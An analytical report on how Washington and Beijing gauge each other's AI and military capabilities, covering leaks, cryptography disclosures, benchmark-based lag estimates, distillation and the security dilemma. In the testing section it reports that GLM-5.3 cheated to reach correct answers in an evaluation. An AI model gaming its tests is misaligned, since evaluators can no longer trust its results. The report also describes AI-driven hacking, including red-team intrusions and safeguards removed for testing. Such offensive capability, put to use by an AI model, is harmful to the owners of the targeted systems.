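When Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of testers that included the NSA, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026). In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that tested the initial public version of Astra would have been testing a model with those capabilities restricted.

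The US government sees more than the public does. In August it told the largest American developers that it would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that the government had also briefly cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some of the people who had built it.

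Outsiders know about the NSA's use of Mythos mainly through leaks. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Beijing learned from later accounts that the model had been tested against highly protected foreign networks, but this is much less useful than knowing which networks it could enter.

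These leaks may have helped Washington. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said in August that the Chinese "realize there is a gap in capability" and seemed more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons. Green and Long expect roughly this political benefit from revealing a capability.

Much of the concealment in China consists of closing records that used to be open. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing rules on sending data abroad. Services that sell company registration records limited what overseas users could look up, and procurement notices became harder to reach from outside China.

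Foreign analysts had relied on dissertations to learn what problems military laboratories were working on, company registries to learn who owned suppliers, and tenders to learn what the PLA wanted to buy. The restrictions are far from complete, since Probasco still found thousands of purchasing documents. But Beijing may be leaving open only the records it does not mind analysts seeing.

Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies also disclose less about attacks that use their models. In early July, attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and break into at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli security firm that described the attack, could not determine which model the attackers used. The case supports Lee's point about visibility better than his point about Chinese companies, because the model might not have been Chinese.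 And if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had nothing to report.

### The encryption announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They had told the US government first, and had consulted it about "what to disclose and when".

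Anthropic had been much more open about results that did not threaten any system in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin joked that this attack would require a quantum computer larger than the universe.

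Green and Long's theory fits this pattern, since publishing a usable attack would have given it to every rival. Standard practice in computer security also fits, because researchers withhold details until people have had time to fix a flaw. A Chinese analyst could not tell from the silence alone whether the Americans were protecting the public, an intelligence source, or both.

Beijing could infer a good deal about the weakness itself from public information. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and had listed older methods to look for. The same day, Valsorda (2026) pointed out in a public post, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections, but not larger curves or RSA, an older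 method. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no advance in quantum ones.

His reading is plausible but not certain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as broken, and that none had approval for national security systems anyway. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so a method it omits may still be safe.

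People with inside knowledge did not make things clearer. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the warning also covered RSA (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

Beijing could at least be fairly sure that the Americans were not bluffing. British officials confirmed the discovery, and both companies said they would replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, several years early. They would be unlikely to take on that expense to support a lie. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggested that a capable Chinese laboratory might find them too.

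But Beijing could not learn how an attack worked or what it cost. US agencies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which Valsorda thought might mean that only a few organisations could afford to exploit them. The NSA would be one of them. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the agency had known of the weakness for a decade and spoke up only because AI models had made it impossible to keep secret. Wang is speculating, but a Chinese security official would struggle to rule it out.

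The NSA may also lose intelligence on China because of the warning. SM2, China's national standard for this type of encryption, uses a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right, Chinese government systems might share the weakness, and Beijing now has a reason to replace them. Washington may have decided that protecting its own systems and those of American companies mattered more than reading Chinese messages.

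American analysts had a similar problem with Chinese discoveries. In late November, researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that all of this work concerned experimental systems. Americans could not tell from this whether Chinese models were unable to break the encryption already in use or Beijing was keeping such a result secret.

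### Who gains from exaggeration

Vague warnings leave room for exaggeration, even when nobody plans it. Bitcoin's price fell sharply that week, and Elon Musk declared that "older protocols are no longer secure". Segal points out in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the warnings did not say this. In *The world is not ending*, a US official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) by Saturday that people did not need to hoard food.

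A striking claim can also spread more widely than the facts behind it. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) carried a remark by the NSA's chief that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". A US official told Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, that this happened in a red-team test, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Testers may start with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain. The remark is therefore poor evidence of how Mythos would perform against a Chinese network, though it probably alarmed people in Beijing.

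AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what their models can do. A model too dangerous to release impresses investors, but a company that frightens governments too much may invite restrictions. In September, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, both were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. An outsider therefore cannot correct for the bias in their statements by always assuming that they overstate.

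The armed services and their suppliers have a simpler interest in making China look formidable, because a service seeking a larger budget or a company selling drones does better if Congress believes that Chinese drones are ahead. The former official who called giving up Mythos "unilateral disarmament" was defending a tool that the NSA valued. Having such an interest doesn't make these people wrong. Those who gain most from a threat assessment often know the most about the threat, so a sceptic who ignores them to avoid bias also loses information.

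People also use the same estimate for opposite purposes, treating the US lead as either too small to risk or large enough to bargain with. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, opponents inside and outside the Trump administration replied "What about China?" because they feared losing a lead of about six months. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington could hold good talks on AI with Beijing "because we are in the lead", according to The Cipher Brief.

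A weaker state also has a reason to exaggerate. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of a state's capability, its will, and its rival's belief in both. If that belief is zero, so is deterrence, however strong the state is. A state with modest forces can therefore increase deterrence by strengthening its rival's belief, which costs less than building better weapons.

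Soviet warships of the late Cold War carried their missiles and antennae on deck, in plain view. American ships looked feeble by comparison because they stored their missiles, which were better, inside the hull. Holmes suspects that the appearance of China's newer destroyers may be similarly misleading, though he admits that outsiders cannot tell. The destroyers look like American ones, and some Chinese specialists call them "China Aegis" after the American combat system.

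Bluffing should be even easier with AI, because a rehearsed drone display can look just like an autonomous one. The danger is that a rival believes the bluff and speeds up its own work, as American drone makers did after the September 2025 parade. Sometimes the state may want that reaction. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal a capability to make a competitor spend money defending against something it only partly understands.

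Chinese companies may also want to look worse equipped than they are. A US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips. If so, the company has a strong reason to understate how much hardware it has, and estimates of Chinese training compute based on its public statements will be too low.

### What open weights leave out

China's leading laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign analysts can test those models for months. But each laboratory chooses which version to publish and may keep a more capable one private.

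Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that completes 90% of the tasks on a hacking test. To limit misuse, it then trains a second version without any material about cyberattacks. The second version completes 80% of the tasks, and the laboratory publishes only that version.

An American analyst who tested the published weights would find that the model completed 80% of the tasks. The laboratory would still have a stronger model that completed 90%, failing half as often, and could give it to the PLA. The analyst could not detect the stronger model by examining the published weights, so would not know it existed if the laboratory had kept it secret.

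Published weights are still a good guide to the least a country can do, because anyone with the file can reproduce the result. They don't reliably show its maximum capabilities, because users can train the missing material back in and a military can add its own data and tools.

### What silence tells a rival

In an ordinary market, buyers can learn from a seller's silence. The owner of a sound used car will happily show a clean inspection report, so buyers suspect anyone who doesn't show one. This inference works because the seller loses nothing by showing the report and buyers can trust the inspector. But a state that reveals an exploit may make it useless, and its rival has no trusted third party to verify the state's claims.

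Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China has drones that can coordinate an attack without radio. If China has them, it will stay silent 90% of the time, to protect them. If it does not, it will stay silent 80% of the time and bluff the other 20%. When China says nothing, the analyst can update the estimate with Bayes' rule:

P(has them, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

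Silence raised the estimate by three percentage points. A boast would have a larger effect, lowering it to 33%, because in this example China boasts twice as often when it lacks the drones as when it has them. If China boasted only 5% of the time when it lacked them, the same boast would raise the estimate to 67%. These figures are invented, and analysts struggle to make a real estimate because nobody knows how often Beijing bluffs.

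Silence is more informative when it follows regular publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A foreign reader of Chinese journals might once have noticed a similar gap if drone-swarm specialists had suddenly stopped publishing. Such a gap is harder to spot now that whole categories of Chinese records have closed at once, whether or not they concerned weapons.

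## How each side estimates the other, and how well it has done

American analysts test Chinese models, count chips, read contracts and journals, watch parades and recruit spies. This gives them good evidence about the models they can download, some evidence about what the PLA is trying to buy, and very little about how its units would use AI in a war or how well they would perform.

### Testing released models

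The US government tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That November it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time.

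CAISI can test Chinese models without the developers' cooperation because Chinese laboratories publish their weights. It downloads the weights, runs the model on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and repeats one or two of the developer's published results to check that nothing is broken. It then gives the model a fixed set of tasks and records how many it completes. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company. Mythos Preview is the first version of Anthropic's Mythos.

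| Score, % | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public test) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing real software bugs (public) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (public) | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |

The two countries' models score about the same in mathematics, but the private programming test shows a large gap. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or because the answers are all over the web, but not on questions they have never seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6.

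Hacking tests are probably the most useful ones for a military planner, because the skill carries over fairly directly to real operations. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked it, in the first of two tests, to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker take over the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

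The second job was to break through a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

Three weeks after that assessment, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had in April. They work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and may gain from warnings about a free rival, but they cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The July result described Kimi K3 fairly, but it was a poor guide to what a Chinese laboratory could do a month later.

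Several known errors make Chinese models look weaker than they are. A prompt recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%, and CAISI may have missed other improvements of this kind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* acknowledges that weak elicitation probably led it to slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models. A military could spend months on elicitation and could also train away a model's refusals.

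Other errors make the models look more capable than they are. The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model got some answers right by cheating. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Results also vary even within one office. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on exploits in its assessment of that model and at 24% in the comparison with Kimi K3.

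### Turning scores into months

Politicians and journalists usually want one number, the months by which China is behind. CAISI gets it by treating models as students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of completing the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds half the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI looked for when the best American models were at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which came out about eight months before V4 Pro.

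DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek had chosen the tests. CAISI committed to a set of tests, two of them not public, before seeing the results.

*How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) used a simpler method. It set thresholds at every 5% of the score on 17 tests, then measured the time between the first closed model (one whose weights stay private) reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The roughly 110 measurements gave a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Using only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference for the period since mid-2024.

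The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, much as Ho and colleagues did. It found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three.

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, on tests it chose | about 2 |
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | Open and closed models, broad index | 3 |
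| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models, broad index | 4 |
| Ihle and colleagues | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 |
| Ihle and colleagues | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, but the period matters too. Epoch has also published an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, which includes the early period when they were more than a year behind. People who quote a range as wide as three to twelve months may be allowing for these choices.

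Small differences in a score can also shift the lag a lot. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. An analyst who matches Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gets a lag of eight months, and one who matches it with Gemini gets five. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which covers everything from slightly below GPT-5 to slightly above GPT-5.5, released that same week. (Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, so the comparison is less uncertain than the range suggests.)

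All of these figures describe past gaps, because a lag can be measured only once the trailing side has caught up. In July no Chinese model in the joint tests had achieved arbitrary code execution, so nobody could yet say how many months behind they were in that capability. If Fasano and colleagues are right, GLM-5.3 then matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic had announced it.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew a stronger conclusion in a report of 20 November 2026. They wrote that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. A four-month lag is shorter than six months, but it falls within the range that UK AISI had already published in July, and it concerns one skill. Anthropic had also moved on to stronger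 models in the meantime.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about what they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The House Homeland Security Committee report says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs, and concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on those outputs.

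In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000 exchanges, which seems too few to explain most of what its models can do. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

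Chinese officials have called the American accusations groundless. DeepSeek's researchers gave a more specific answer during the review of their 2025 *Nature* paper, telling the referees that they had not trained R1, the company's best-known model, on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which probably contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a model trained on such pages may behave much like one trained on output collected through a fraudulent account.

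Distillation makes a lag in months harder to interpret. Suppose one Chinese laboratory does all its own research and matches each American model six months later. A second would need two years on its own but takes six months by copying the American model. Both lag by six months, but if American companies blocked the copying, the second would fall far behind and the first would be barely affected. If the House chairmen are right, China's laboratories are mostly like the second. The evidence they cite shows that copying happened, but not how much of the progress would have happened without it.

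Copying may also produce uneven models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse to write attacks, so their outputs contain few examples to copy. GLM-5.3 weakens this argument, because Z.ai somehow got past the obstacle within weeks.

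The origin of a model's skill makes little difference to an officer defending a network, but it matters much more to a government deciding whether export controls or account bans would slow China down.

### Counting chips

Analysts estimate China's computing power from satellite photographs, trade records and company statements. The errors are large, as the estimate for an imaginary data centre showed earlier, but open weights provide a shortcut for individual models. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of weights in use, multiplied by the number of text fragments the model reads. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights at a time and read about 30 trillion fragments:

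6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

Epoch AI lists the same figure and marks it as likely to be right. It labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative" because American companies don't publish these numbers, so on this point Western outsiders know more about Chinese laboratories than about American ones.

Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5, yet the two have nearly the same capability score (147.4 and 148.2). Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, so it benefited from newer methods and perhaps from distillation. The Grok estimate could also be badly wrong. An analyst who ranked the two by compute would still have expected Grok 4 to score much higher.

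Counts of all the chips in China miss smuggled ones, as well as computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Contracts, patents and journals

The best public evidence of what the PLA has ordered comes from the notices it publishes when it wants to buy something or has chosen a supplier. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET, examined more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. It concluded that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, much of it on drones and other autonomous vehicles, and that most of the suppliers were private companies.

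A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 notices of AI-related awards made to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers and research institutes were still the biggest winners. But among the 338 organisations with at least two awards, almost three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. An American official who watched only the famous state companies would have missed most of the suppliers.

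These records are good evidence of what the PLA wants and whom it pays, but much weaker evidence of whether the product worked. A notice for drone-swarm software may lead to a fielded weapon, a failed prototype or an unread report. The most sensitive purchases never appear in public, so the sample leans towards routine work, and the $1.6 billion is best read as a minimum. The jump from 343 contracts to 2,857 is weak evidence of growth, because the two studies covered different periods and kinds of notice.

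Patents have similar problems and some of their own. China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, by which time several newer generations of models may have been released. It keeps defence patents secret. Local governments have also paid companies and universities to file patents, so a high patent count may reflect the subsidies. Patents are more useful for showing who works with whom, for instance when a university and an arms maker appear on the same application.

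Military journals show what Chinese officers worry about, as the 59 articles Bresnick reviewed did. They also contain a great deal about the US armed forces, whose wars and doctrine PLA writers study closely, so a reader in Washington can mistake a Chinese summary of an American idea for a Chinese plan. A complaint made by many authors is stronger evidence than one ambitious article, and it is stronger still if the same problem later appears in a purchasing notice.

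### Parades, exercises and spies

A parade shows that a machine, or at least its shell, exists. Exercises show more because they last longer and involve real units. Analysts can record how many drones fly at once, how far they go from their controllers and how much radio traffic they need. But even a swarm that keeps its formation when the radio traffic stops may only be following a rehearsed route.

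The American record of judging how well armies will fight is discouraging. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US agencies had watched its army for decades, counted its tanks accurately and correctly predicted the attack. Many officials still expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had misjudged morale, supply and command, which also determine whether an army can use AI well. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so analysts have even less evidence for judging it.

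In principle a spy could report on these things directly. The CIA has released recruitment videos in Mandarin aimed at Chinese officials, which suggests that it wants more sources than it has. China, for its part, has benefited from theft. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a business in China. Such documents can show how a rival builds its systems, but they go out of date quickly and don't show how good next year's model will be.

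Outsiders can't judge how accurately intelligence agencies have estimated military AI capabilities, because the estimates are secret and no war has tested them. Even the House report has a classified annex. Public estimates are almost entirely about commercial models, and one release was an especially hard test of them.

### DeepSeek R1 as a test of forecasting

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published its weights and an account of how it was trained. R1 matched several of the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. Ihle and colleagues put the lag at 4.3 months.

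Even before R1 came out, anyone who had tested DeepSeek's V3 would have had good reason to doubt a two-year lead. V3, the model R1 was built on, was released in December 2024 but got far less attention. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives it a combined score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was seven months old when V3 came out.

Many people then overreacted. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors had focused on a training cost of $5.6 million. That figure, from DeepSeek's paper on V3, covers the final training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research, failed experiments and what the company paid for its chips. A fair comparison would have been with the cost of an American model's final run rather than an American company's whole budget.

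Some commentators also concluded, prematurely, that China had caught up. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 appeared, and Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since. It was also premature to claim that R1 proved export controls useless. DeepSeek trained V3 on a type of Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023, so R1 was little evidence of what the tighter rules would do.

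Schmidt's estimate was off by well over a year. The investors who sold Nvidia a week after the release had much better information than he did but still misread it, mostly because they compared unlike things.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts have more documents to work from than their American counterparts. They can read the Pentagon's budget requests, senators' complaints about slow training, and court filings from its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester also publishes annual reports on which systems have performed badly. Americans have no access to Chinese equivalents of these documents.

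CAISI's reports also help Beijing. To compare Chinese models with the strongest American ones, the centre tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57% on exploits and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. A Chinese reader who has never had access to Mythos can therefore learn roughly how good it was at this task.

Direct testing is harder for the Chinese side. American companies keep the weights of their best models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. Chinese testers can get in through intermediaries, and the proxy networks used for distillation would serve just as well for an evaluation. But they would meet the public safeguards, and the company could notice and close the accounts. They cannot retrain the model to see what it does without its refusals, as Americans can with GLM-5.3. They also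 can't see unreleased models, what the NSA does with Mythos, or whether an American commander would trust Maven's advice. (Chinese specialists have written about what American AI could do to their nuclear forces, where such gaps are especially worrying.)

Washington knows more about China's AI models than Beijing knows about American ones, but Beijing knows more about US military plans and spending than Washington knows about China's.

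The accuracy of Chinese estimates is hard to judge because the official ones are secret. Some prominent Chinese engineers have been gloomier about their country's prospects than American politicians have. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Seven months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which caught up with one restricted model in one field. That doesn't refute Tang, who was talking about the whole frontier. Chinese executives also have reasons to sound modest, such as wanting more chips from their government and less attention from Washington.

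### Faster assessments

The CNAS report *Red Lines* proposes a public risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. For R1, the deadline would have been 23 January 2025, four days before the market fell. An official explanation of what the $5.6 million covered might have calmed some investors and given Congress useful information.

CAISI is not yet that fast. It took seven days to publish its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for Kimi K3, 22 days to complete its report on GLM-5.2, and 34 to publish on GLM-5.3, whose weights came out later than the model. Quick assessments can also be less precise. CAISI based its overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on a single test, so the margin of error was wider than for any other model in the comparison. After three days, testers would probably have even less evidence, and weak elicitation would make a dangerous model look safe. In a sensible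 version of the CNAS idea, testers would give a wide range at first and a corrected figure some weeks later, after they had tried to remove the safeguards and improve the model.

Analysts could also publish forecasts that others can check. UK AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. If it had also given a probability that one would do so by the end of August, others could have used GLM-5.3 to score that forecast.

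These proposals need a stable office to carry them out. In a letter to the commerce secretary in August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and the next had resigned after three months. He also said CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In early December, the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments was still GLM-5.3, by then almost four months old.

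American testers also need Chinese companies to keep publishing their models' weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, American testers would face the same obstacles that Chinese testers face now.

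## How uncertainty speeds up development

Defence planners must decide what to buy before budget deadlines, even when they cannot tell what a rival has built. Many use worst-case planning, which means preparing for the strongest capability the rival might have rather than the most likely one. The rival's planners see the new purchases, have the same trouble interpreting them, and prepare for the worst too.

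### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of how peaceful states end up arming against each other. He starts with Rousseau's story of a group of hunters who can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to anything else, but one who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit himself, so suspicion alone can ruin the hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superhuman AI is a trust dilemma of this kind. A trust dilemma differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would want to cheat even if it were sure the other would not.

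Much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy between the world wars to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any country with a coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which he splits into two questions. Does it take more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the rival spends on attacking forces? Once the forces exist, is it better to strike first or to wait? The answer to the first question mostly affects arms races, and the answer to the second mostly affects crises.

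The other question is whether outsiders can distinguish forces that protect a country from forces that attack one. Fixed forts cannot invade anybody, but tanks can be used for both attack and defence. Where the two kinds of force differ, neighbours can see when a peaceful state buys only the defensive kind, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
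|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot distinguish offensive from defensive forces | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and each side is tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often arm without threatening each other much |
| Outsiders can distinguish them | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Governments' beliefs about a technology can matter more than the technology itself. Before 1914 European leaders thought attackers had a big advantage, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already had, Europe would have been in the safest of his four worlds.

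*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) is less hopeful about a world where defence has the advantage. If defensive weapons are better value, aggressive states will buy them too, so buying them proves little about a state's motives. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to show it is peaceful.

### Where AI fits

AI does not fit in a single place in Jervis's table. In computer networks, the same model can find flaws for an attacker to exploit and for a defender to patch. Whether attack or defense has the advantage may depend on how quickly a country's hospitals and water companies install updates. The two uses are nearly impossible to distinguish from outside. The NSA has used Mythos for both, and a Chinese observer who knew only that the agency had the model could not tell which use mattered more.

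Drones are a little easier to classify as offensive or defensive. In Ukraine they have mostly helped whichever side is holding ground, because vehicles that cross open country get hit. They should also help Taiwan's defenders, since an invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea. Jervis treats short range as a sign of a defensive weapon, and by that test a small attack drone that flies 20 kilometres is much less threatening than a jet drone that accompanies fighters. But Jervis also quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would hardly call American drones there defensive.

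Software that helps find nuclear missiles belongs in the worst corner of the table. A country that could locate and destroy all of a rival's missiles could attack without fear of retaliation. Jervis described an earlier version of this problem, in which the ships and aircraft that the United States needed to protect its Atlantic convoys could also hunt the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images has the same double use, because an army also needs it against conventional missiles.

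Outsiders cannot tell whether most military AI is meant for attack or defence. Nobody yet knows which of the two it favours, and planners tend to assume the more dangerous case, that it favours attack.

### The arithmetic of the worst case

Preparing for the worst can be rational. Suppose an American planner thinks there is a 20% chance that Chinese drones can coordinate an attack without radio, and a defence against them would cost $5 billion. If the drones exist and the United States has no defence, the expected damage is equivalent to $100 billion, after allowing for how unlikely a war is. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.2 × $100 billion, or $20 billion, so the planner buys the defence.

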